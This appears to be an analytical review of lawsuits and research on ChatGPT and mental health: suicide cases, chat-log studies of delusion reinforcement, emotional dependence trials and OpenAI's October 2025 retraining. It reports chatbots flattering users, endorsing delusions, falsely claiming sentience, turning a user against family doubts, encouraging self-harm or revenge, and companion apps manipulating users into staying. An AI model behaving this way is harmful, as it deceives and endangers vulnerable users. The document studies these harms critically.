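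Judge Ethan Schulman, who is now overseeing the coordinated cases, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Swift reports that the litigation could last years. Habib's lawyers expect his family's suit to join it.

A federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself is proceeding separately. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected OpenAI's request that the case give way to the state litigation. According to the Daily Journal, one of his reasons was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks OpenAI knew about, and it may have known different things about self-harm and about harm to others. He ruled only on where the case would proceed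 and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI's companies. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14. They accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and of creating a public nuisance. Geo News (2026) reports that they want court orders changing how ChatGPT deals with young users, as well as penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young people who were harmed.

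Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI replied that its teen version has safeguards against self-harm content, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average is weak evidence about the users in the lawsuits, because a small number of teenagers could spend hours a day with the chatbot without noticeably changing an average over millions of short homework sessions.

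The states' deception claims concern what OpenAI told the public, so they may depend less than the families' suits on proving why a particular person died. The families' central claims remain undecided. In early 2026, an article by lawyers on Mondaq noted that the court in the Raine case had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. The suit over Sewell Setzer, a Character.AI user, offers little guidance because it settled before the court reached the merits. When the eight states sued in October, Geo News noted that nobody had yet proved the allegations in court.

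### Whether ChatGPT caused the deaths

Even when a chat log shows that ChatGPT gave a reply that OpenAI's own rules forbid, it can't establish that the person would have lived if the reply had been different. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI even contests whether the death can be attributed to any cause, with the words "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event".

Some people would die by suicide after talking to ChatGPT even if it had no effect on anyone, because more than a million of its users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose 10 out of every 100,000 users died by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 deaths a year, and many of those people would have left chat logs. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 800 deaths a year, and lawyers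 could find dozens of terrible conversations in either case.

Lawsuits are also a very selective sample, because they come from families who found the conversations, thought the replies were harmful and decided to sue. Someone who read a referral, called the helpline and recovered is unlikely to appear in a court file. The hundred referrals that OpenAI counts in Raine's chats show only what ChatGPT recommended, not what anyone did about it. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to know how many people sought help after a conversation who would not have done so otherwise.

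The details of a case can still make it more or less plausible that ChatGPT contributed to a death. If ChatGPT turned Alice Carrier against crisis hotlines, as her mother alleges, it made her less likely to call one. Habib's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. This makes other explanations less likely but does not rule them out, because teenagers can hide distress. ChatGPT may also have contributed to a death that had several causes, so neither evidence of a prior illness nor a bad reply would settle whether OpenAI was at fault.

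Comparing large groups of users would give better evidence. Companies often release a new model to some people before others, and researchers could compare suicide rates in the two groups if the order was random. Assuming 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need to follow roughly 16 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. OpenAI has enough users, but it would have to match their accounts to death records, which would mean examining some of the most private information people give it.

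## How a chatbot reinforces delusions

A message about suicide usually calls for a standard reply, such as a helpline number. A delusion is harder for a model to recognize because it can begin as a physics question, a screenplay or an idea for an invention. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people, one of whom was given a mistaken explanation by a chatbot while discussing physics. The user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and the chatbot flattered them when they decided to notify space agencies. Another user asked for career advice and later began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

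### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a user offers an unusual idea and the model affirms it. In the logs, chatbots often rephrased and extended what the user said, then told the user that they were unique and that the idea had grand implications. One chatbot described a user's suggestion as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". When another user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, a chatbot produced a new framework for physics, "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then developed further with the chatbot.

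When a chatbot praises a user's physics theory, it is responding to the user's own account, and post-training may have made agreeable replies more likely. To the user, though, the praise can look like a second opinion from something that has read a great deal of physics. A user who takes it as confirmation comes back with a bolder version of the theory. The earlier praise is now part of the model's input, which makes more praise more likely. Safeguards for suicidal users probably weaken in the same way.

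*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on how psychiatric patients use chatbots, cites the term "amplification spiral" for the way a chatbot reinforces delusions. The chatbot adopts the user's way of speaking, tailors its replies to them and agrees with them. On this account, it helps build the delusion as well as failing to correct it.

Friends and family can interrupt the loop, but the chatbot may dismiss their objections. One user in the logs showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in "danger" for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". A user who believes this can treat further objections as part of the cover-up.

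In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and four colleagues describe a minority of users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and argue that the danger rarely appears at a single tipping point. These users may first lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively and withdraw from other people, while nothing in the chat looks overtly unsafe.

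Psychiatrists knew of a similar pattern between people long before chatbots. In *folie à deux*, a vulnerable person forms a false belief, and their relationship with someone else progressively strengthens it. A chatbot might strengthen a user's delusion in the same way, or the user might only be telling it about a delusion that would have developed much the same without it. The chat logs offer some evidence on which happened.

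### What the 19 chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues obtained the logs from people who answered a survey about chatbot harm and from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The 19 usable logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages and the longest has 5,067. Of the messages for which the model is recorded, 81% come from chats with GPT-4o and about 12% from GPT-5.

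After reading samples of the logs, the team defined 28 features of messages, which they call codes. Some apply to users, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to chatbots, such as claiming to be sentient. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes, and 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

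The researchers then labeled 560 examples themselves and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.566 between the language model and the human majority, and 0.613 among the humans, so even trained readers often disagreed about these messages.

In the 280 randomly drawn examples, the language model also marked more matches (49) than the human majority did (25). Its reliability varied widely between codes. Humans agreed on 13 of the 14 messages it labeled as claims of sentience, but on only 4 of the 13 it labeled as giving the user or the chat grand significance.

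With that caution, these are the main results for an average participant:

| Feature | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user's views | 65% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
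| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages |

Moore and colleagues also combined six codes into a measure of sycophancy. In their text, they report it in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but the caption to their chart gives the figure as "more than 70%". Either figure is high, though the measure is broad enough to include summarizing what the user just said, which a good listener also does.

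All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to be. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed sentience, they continued for over 50% longer. These replies may keep people talking, but people who have already fallen in love with a chatbot also have their own reasons to continue.

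The researchers checked every user message that the language model had labeled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 about violence toward others. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

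Chatbots discouraged violence after only 16.7% of users' violent messages. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated it: a third of cases in one chart and 17% in the accompanying text. One user believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge.

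That exchange is alarming even if such replies are rare, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often they occur. Humans agreed with the language model's label for only 3 of the 10 messages it had marked as facilitating violence, and for the same share of those it had marked as facilitating self-harm. Only two participants wrote five or more violent messages, and only three wrote five or more suicidal ones.

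Participants in the study by Moore and colleagues came forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study can therefore show what delusional conversations look like, but not how often flattery leads to one. Millions of other people may have received the same praise and ignored it. One participant supplied 31% of all the messages, although averaging across participants keeps that person from dominating the percentages in the table.

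### Who influences whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs to estimate how much the user and the chatbot each influenced the other. They labeled each message only by whether it endorsed a delusion. Users endorsed one in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6%. Chatbots usually write longer messages, which may explain part of the difference.

A delusional message can affect what the other side writes next and what the same side writes next. This gives four kinds of influence: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, chatbot on itself and user on themselves. The model predicts the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. If p is the probability, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For a user's message:

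log-odds = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂

The baseline a applies when no earlier message has endorsed a delusion. The accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages is z₁, that of the user's own is z₂, and b₁ and b₂ are the strengths of these influences. The equation for a chatbot's message has the same form. At each turn, z changes as follows:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here u counts the delusional messages that have arrived since the last update, and λ sets how quickly their influence fades. That influence has a half-life of ln 2/λ, measured in turns of the person or chatbot whose message the model is predicting. If new delusional messages arrive before the influence of the old ones has faded, z builds up.

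Mehta and colleagues estimated these values:

| Influence | Strength (b) | Decay (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average addition to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

Users have a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them is weaker at first but lasts longer. On average, the largest influence is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

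The baseline log-odds of endorsing a delusion are −2.57 for a chatbot's message and −2.98 for a user's, or chances of 7% and 5%. Suppose a user opens a new conversation with a delusional message. By the time the chatbot replies, the message's influence has faded to e^(−1.51), or 0.22, so it adds 0.22 × 5.68 = 1.25 to the chatbot's log-odds. The total is −1.32, which gives the reply about a 21% chance of endorsing a delusion.

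If the chatbot endorses the user's first delusional message, the chance that the user's next message will also be delusional is about 16%, compared with about 10% after a sober reply. If the user writes a second delusional message, the conversation then contains two delusional messages from the user and one from the chatbot, and the chance of another endorsement rises to 48%.

After a long run of messages in which both the user and the chatbot endorse the delusion, the chance that the chatbot's next reply also endorses it is 96%. If the user then sends an ordinary message, the chance falls only to 86%, because the chatbot's earlier replies still push it toward endorsement. After five replies that don't endorse the delusion, with the user writing nothing delusional in the meantime, the chance would fall to about 18%. These percentages are for an average user, and the 19 participants differed.

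Training a model to flatter users less might therefore not be enough. Mehta and colleagues treat sycophancy as the influence between user and chatbot, and they found that it mattered less than the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies. They recommend testing whether a model can recover after a bad reply as well as whether it avoids giving one. Starting a new conversation should help, since this resets the accumulated influence to zero in their equations. In practice, memory across chats or text the user pastes in could bring some of it back.

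To test whether the chatbot affects the user, the team refitted the statistical model without that influence. The full version predicted the users' messages much better. The standard statistic for comparing the two was 2,988, and about 16 would have been enough to make chance an unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). However, with more than 180,000 user messages, even a small effect would easily pass this test.

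The test also shows only that chatbot messages help predict later user messages, not that they cause them. Someone entering a manic episode might write more delusional messages every hour and draw more delusional replies. Labeling errors could produce a similar pattern. The language model that labeled the messages missed about a fifth of the delusional user messages in a check against human raters. If it missed a user's delusional message but caught the chatbot's endorsement of it, the chatbot would appear to have introduced a delusion that the user had already expressed. Mehta and colleagues' model treats every label as correct, so it can't adjust for these errors.

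### Reports from users, families and hospitals

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a larger set of cases, also from the Human Line Project. The group collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After duplicates and unusable answers were removed, there were 95 accounts from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68% of the accounts.

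Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third rater settled their disagreements. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, with grandiose beliefs in 58 of these and persecutory beliefs in 35. The most common theme, in 47 accounts, was that the AI was conscious. Hospital admissions came up in 39 of all 185 accounts, and lost jobs in 31. Four of the relatives and friends described a death by suicide.

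The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions. It may also have done so in some of the other 52, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about validation and many of them may never have seen the chats. Only 3 of the 185 accounts mentioned a chatbot challenging someone's beliefs.

Before the third rater stepped in, the pairs of raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present and on whether the chatbot had validated beliefs (kappa 0.52 for both). Short accounts written months later often don't show how firmly someone held a belief. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records or chat logs.

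Morrin and colleagues found that the harm mostly began in the second and third quarters of 2025. They note that in April, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT memory across chats. The timing suggests a link, but only 86 accounts included a usable date. The reporting form opened in August 2025, when people were most likely to report events from the previous few months. ChatGPT was also gaining users, and the April update lasted only days.

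These accounts only weakly confirm the chat logs, because the Human Line Project supplied material for both and some people may appear in each. The researchers also have ties that could bias them in different directions. Morrin and a coauthor have OpenAI funding for other mental health research, and another coauthor runs the Human Line Project. Moore and colleagues received a gift from OpenAI.

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark screened the electronic health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to the university's *New research*. In 38 patients, they judged that using a chatbot seemed to have made a mental illness worse. The harm most often involved delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, and they also reported possible worsening of mania. The researchers were Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen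 and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the group (Petrova, 2026).

Thirty-eight patients out of 54,000 is about 7 in 10,000. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only patients whose doctors or nurses wrote about a chatbot. He may be right, but the count also depends on the researchers' judgment of what made each patient worse. He attributes the rise in such notes over time partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology. Some patients used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

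The Danish study avoids the main weakness of the other samples, which is that people volunteered because they blamed a chatbot. Because it covered only psychiatric patients, however, their records can suggest that chatbots make an existing illness worse but provide little evidence about people who were well.

Østergaard proposed in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He thought the conversations would seem realistic and that users' poor understanding of the technology would leave room for paranoia. The cases are consistent with his prediction, though his team was looking for evidence of its own hypothesis and may have read ambiguous notes in its favor.

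In March 2026, Morrin and others reviewed the risks and possible mechanisms in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. According to Rachel Sim, who covered the paper for a technology news site, the researchers acknowledge that chatbots can provide companionship and therapeutic dialogue but warn that they may also worsen psychotic symptoms. The researchers call for users and clinicians to help design safeguards.

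### Whether chatbots cause delusions, worsen them or supply their content

Radio and television shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them, and chatbots almost certainly do the same, as when someone believes that a chatbot is conscious. If this were chatbots' only effect, the same people might have become ill anyway and believed something else. The content could still do harm, though, because it can determine whom a person threatens. The man who threatened an AI company's staff targeted them because of what he believed about his AI girlfriend.

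Chatbots may also make a delusion worse. Many people hold odd beliefs without being ill, and clinicians look at how much a belief occupies someone, how firmly they hold it and how much distress it causes. A chatbot that is always available to discuss a theory could easily make someone more preoccupied with it and more convinced of it. The chat logs are only indirect evidence of this, because the labels on messages don't measure how firmly someone holds a belief.

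Individual cases can describe the circumstances in more detail. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians describe a patient whose chatbot use they considered one of several factors affecting the patient's behavior, engagement with treatment and mental state, but not the primary cause of the psychosis. Such cases and the Danish records make worsening symptoms the best supported of the harmful effects beyond the content itself, although neither source has a comparison group.

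The evidence that chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker. Morrin and colleagues' raters coded 83 of the 185 accounts as a suspected first episode of a mental illness, but agreement on this was poor (kappa 0.35). Of the 95 people who described their own experience, 52 reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8 reported a psychotic disorder. The form didn't ask relatives and friends about earlier diagnoses. In a population that uses chatbots constantly, some first episodes will also begin during heavy use by coincidence.

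Heavy use can also be an early symptom. A person becoming manic may sleep little, talk a lot and develop grand plans, and a chatbot is available at four in the morning, when most other people are asleep. The illness might then lead to long conversations, which might in turn make it worse.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some vulnerable people an affirming chatbot and others a more skeptical one, but deliberately prolonging delusions would be unethical. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Morrin and colleagues recommend following people over time and comparing the timing of any harm with the dates of model releases and updates.

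It's also unclear what a better reply would achieve. Therapists have found that flatly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. Mehta and colleagues modeled only the effect of endorsing delusions and left refusals and corrections for later research. A chatbot that stops affirming a false belief would no longer strengthen it, but the user might still believe it.

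## How emotional dependence on a chatbot forms

A person can depend on a chatbot without believing anything false about it. They may know it is a language model and still feel lost when the service is down. Dependence can also form over weeks of conversations that each look harmless, so researchers study it mainly by asking people how they feel and tracking how much they use the chatbot.

### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

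Heavy use means only that someone spends a lot of time with a chatbot. A programmer may use ChatGPT for six hours a day and feel nothing when she closes it. Attachment is a bond. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) applies attachment theory to chatbots, and according to that theory, people bond with a partner who seems safe and reliable. An attached user may miss the chatbot but still work, sleep and see friends as before. Dependence means needing the chatbot and suffering without it, and OpenAI's definition also includes harm to the rest of the user's life.

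Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. They measured four outcomes with separate questionnaires:

- **Loneliness:** eight questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, scored from 1 to 4.
- **Socializing:** the six-question Lubben Social Network Scale, which covers contact with family and friends, scored from 0 to 5.
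- **Emotional dependence:** the "craving" questions of the Affective Dependence Scale, scored from 1 to 5. The originals concern dependence on another person, and the researchers reworded them to ask about needing a chatbot and feeling distress when separated from it.
- **Problematic use:** the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, scored from 1 to 5, which covers compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life.

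None of these alone matches OpenAI's definition. Someone could crave a chatbot but keep all their friends, or lose touch with friends for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

### What may make a chatbot hard to give up

A chatbot is easy to confide in. It is available at any hour, unlike a friend, and costs little or nothing. *How AI Companionship Develops* notes that users also needn't worry about annoying it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of risks in AI companionship, participants expressed dependence after telling a chatbot about their problems and receiving support. One was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That person may have been isolated before using the chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much the support contributed to the dependence.

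A chatbot's memory may strengthen a user's attachment to it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), a conceptual essay, argues that stored notes about a user make the chatbot seem like a stable partner who remembers them. A user who has spent months explaining a divorce to one chatbot would have to start again with another. The argument is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it.

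Claims of affection or sentience could have a similar effect. In the logs of harmful chats, conversations lasted longer after a chatbot made such claims. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who saw the chatbot as a friend, or thought it shared their emotions, were slightly more dependent at the end. But the researchers asked about these perceptions only after the four weeks, so dependence might already have shaped them.

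Some companion apps also discourage people from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation. Their tactics included appealing to guilt, playing on the fear of missing out and pretending to hold the user back. In a sample of the general population, these tactics kept people engaged for longer. This shows that they can delay a goodbye, but a person may send a few more messages out of curiosity or politeness without becoming dependent.

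Once a user has bonded with a chatbot, a change in its behavior can hurt them. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* told a companion chatbot, "It feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship." A company can cause this reaction in many users at once by updating or removing a model, as happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

### Agreement and the wish to return

Agreement has stronger experimental support than the other mechanisms. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had judged all of these writers to be in the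 wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot, randomly assigned to either endorse their actions or disapprove of them. Those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends, than those whose chatbot disapproved. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13% higher.

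This measure records what people said they would do after a single conversation, so it shows how a habit might start. Despite the paper's title, it does not measure dependence as the craving questions do. Sycophancy could also lead to dependence indirectly, because someone who refuses to apologize to a friend may have one fewer person to talk to. Cheng and colleagues did not follow participants long enough to see whether this happens.

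The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from people avoiding a chatbot that criticized them. The researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the two other experiments, which used written scenarios, participants' judgments of the conflict did not differ significantly when the advice had a warmer tone, or when the researchers said an AI rather than a human had written it. Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine is therefore unlikely to cancel the effect of its flattery.

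### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, a daily personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), or a daily impersonal topic (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

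On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but socialized slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The holidays or the time of year might explain both.

The table gives the main differences between groups, apparently in points on each scale. The figures for voice and topic are adjusted for daily time, and the last column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily time. A dash means the main text reports no significant difference.

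| Outcome | Neutral voice vs. text | Engaging voice vs. text | Personal vs. open-ended topics | More daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socializing | — | +0.03 (p = 0.09) | — | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

These differences are small. The largest, for emotional dependence, are about a seventh of the standard deviation among participants after the first week. With so many comparisons, chance could explain some of the weaker results, such as the effect of personal topics on loneliness (p = 0.02).

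An expressive voice did not make people more dependent, and personal conversations were associated with less dependence than open-ended ones. Among people who used ChatGPT for longer, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of these users may have come to rely on ChatGPT for decisions and problem-solving, a kind of dependence that can form without affection for the chatbot.

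The results for voice may look better than they would in ordinary use. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. If extra time causes dependence, adjusting for time hides the harm that the voice causes by keeping people talking. The advantages of voice also shrank with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

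More time spent was consistently associated with worse outcomes, but participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes. A person whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. In the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that people who socialized less at the start tended to use ChatGPT for longer (r = −0.09), and that longer use went with a decline in socializing (r = −0.22). Based on the second correlation, time accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in how much people's socializing changed (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

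The trial could have missed stronger effects. It first measured dependence after a week of use, so any dependence that formed that week counted as part of the starting level. Text and voice users both had access to memory, so its effect is unknown. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Character.AI reports that its users average about 120 minutes a day.

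### Emotional use in ordinary ChatGPT traffic

Phang and colleagues ran classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them, to see how people used the chatbot outside an experiment. The classifiers flagged 25 kinds of emotional cue, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers focused on the people who sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature. About 6,000 of these people wrote or spoke mostly in English.

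Most of these heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, often doing so in less than 1% of their conversations. Among the top tenth of users for each classifier, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group even among heavy users. Because the researchers selected heavy voice users, the result does not show what share of all ChatGPT users talk to it this way.

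They also followed these users for up to three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, emotional cues stayed level or became less frequent for most and rose for a minority, so heavy use did not generally turn into emotional use over that period. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot had encouraged the increases or something had happened in those users' lives.

In the study of ordinary traffic, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, however, text conversations were often more emotional than voice ones. The results probably differ because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, while the trial assigned participants to voice or text at random.

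Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 responses to a survey. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to do so and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. Users who answered the pop-up survey may differ from those who closed it, but the classifiers detected more affection in the conversations of users who called ChatGPT a friend.

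OpenAI employees worked on both studies. The studies describe ChatGPT as it was in late 2024, so they don't show how the sycophantic update of April 2025 or the retraining that October affected dependence.

### What happens over a year

Newer evidence covers a longer period but is less tightly controlled. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult US users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later and confided in it more, even after accounting for how much they did both at the start. This suggests that a bond can grow out of use that began as entertainment. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using the chatbot, so not everyone becomes more attached.

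Initial use did not directly predict well-being a year later. At the follow-up, however, people whose use of Character.AI was one standard deviation more intense spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. One standard deviation less time in person was in turn associated with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a decrease in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced time with others.

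The direction of cause is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the follow-up, so they couldn't adjust for how much company participants had at the start. Someone who moved to a new city might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company. Also, 63% of the original participants did not return, and the most intensive users were especially likely to be missing. Heavier use accompanied less contact with people, as in the 2025 trial, but we can't tell from this study which leads to the other, and it did not measure dependence.

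*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. A four-week follow-up found the word games more habit-forming than the companion, which weakens the claim that companions are inherently addictive. But a habit is different from an attachment, since someone may play a word game every morning without being distressed to miss a day.

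### How companionship can help some people and harm others

Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, provided emotional support and helped people feel heard. Bertina and Shakeri describe research in which many Replika users said it had reduced their loneliness and anxiety, even though they knew it was an AI. Fang and colleagues cite work suggesting that chatbots may sometimes help prevent suicide. Surveys of current users probably overstate these benefits, because people who found a companion useless or upsetting are more likely to have stopped using it.

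A chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term and still cause harm later. Loneliness gives people a reason to call a friend or accept an invitation. If a chatbot relieves it every evening, a user may gradually see less of other people. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, loneliness and socializing both declined slightly on average. This fits the pattern, but the trial can't confirm it because it had no group that used no chatbot. The trial's four weeks may also have been too short for a friendship to weaken noticeably.

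The effect may depend even more on what the chatbot replaces. A housebound person with no visitors loses little human company by talking to one, and might practice saying things that are hard to tell a doctor. A student who stays in to talk to a character instead of meeting friends loses some of their company each time. Both could use the chatbot for the same amount of time each day and report feeling less lonely after a conversation. A time limit or a ban, such as the one Character.AI later imposed on minors' open-ended chats, would treat them the same way.

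## How OpenAI retrained ChatGPT in October 2025

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, with a version retrained to notice distress more reliably and respond to it more safely. OpenAI made these changes mainly through training. It published the results on October 27, together with new rules for its models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 Instant remained in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026.

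### The taxonomies and the clinicians

OpenAI describes a five-step process. First, it maps the ways a kind of conversation can cause harm. It then starts measuring the problem with tests, real conversations and user research, and asks outside mental health experts to check its definitions and policies. After that, it post-trains the model and changes the product around it. Finally, it measures again and revises whatever still falls short.

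The early steps produce a taxonomy for each harm that lists the signs of a sensitive conversation and describes ideal and undesired replies. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form of depression. For emotional reliance, OpenAI had to distinguish healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages the rest of someone's life. The announcement only summarizes the taxonomies, so outsiders can't check a reply against them.

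OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed to this work. Some wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, some rated the safety of replies from different models, and others wrote clinical critiques or gave general advice. OpenAI doesn't break the total down by task, so it's unclear how many wrote anything the model could have learned from.

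### What OpenAI has not disclosed about the training

OpenAI says it post-trained the model and the taxonomies helped teach it, but gives almost no further detail. It could have trained the model to imitate the clinicians' ideal replies, or used those replies only for comparison. It has not disclosed how many examples it used, whether they included real users' conversations, or whether the automated graders that later tested the model also supplied its reward during training.

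OpenAI also hasn't explained how it balanced the new training against the reward for users' approval, which had contributed to the sycophantic update in April. A model could learn to handle an obvious crisis well and still flatter someone whose physics theory doesn't yet sound delusional.

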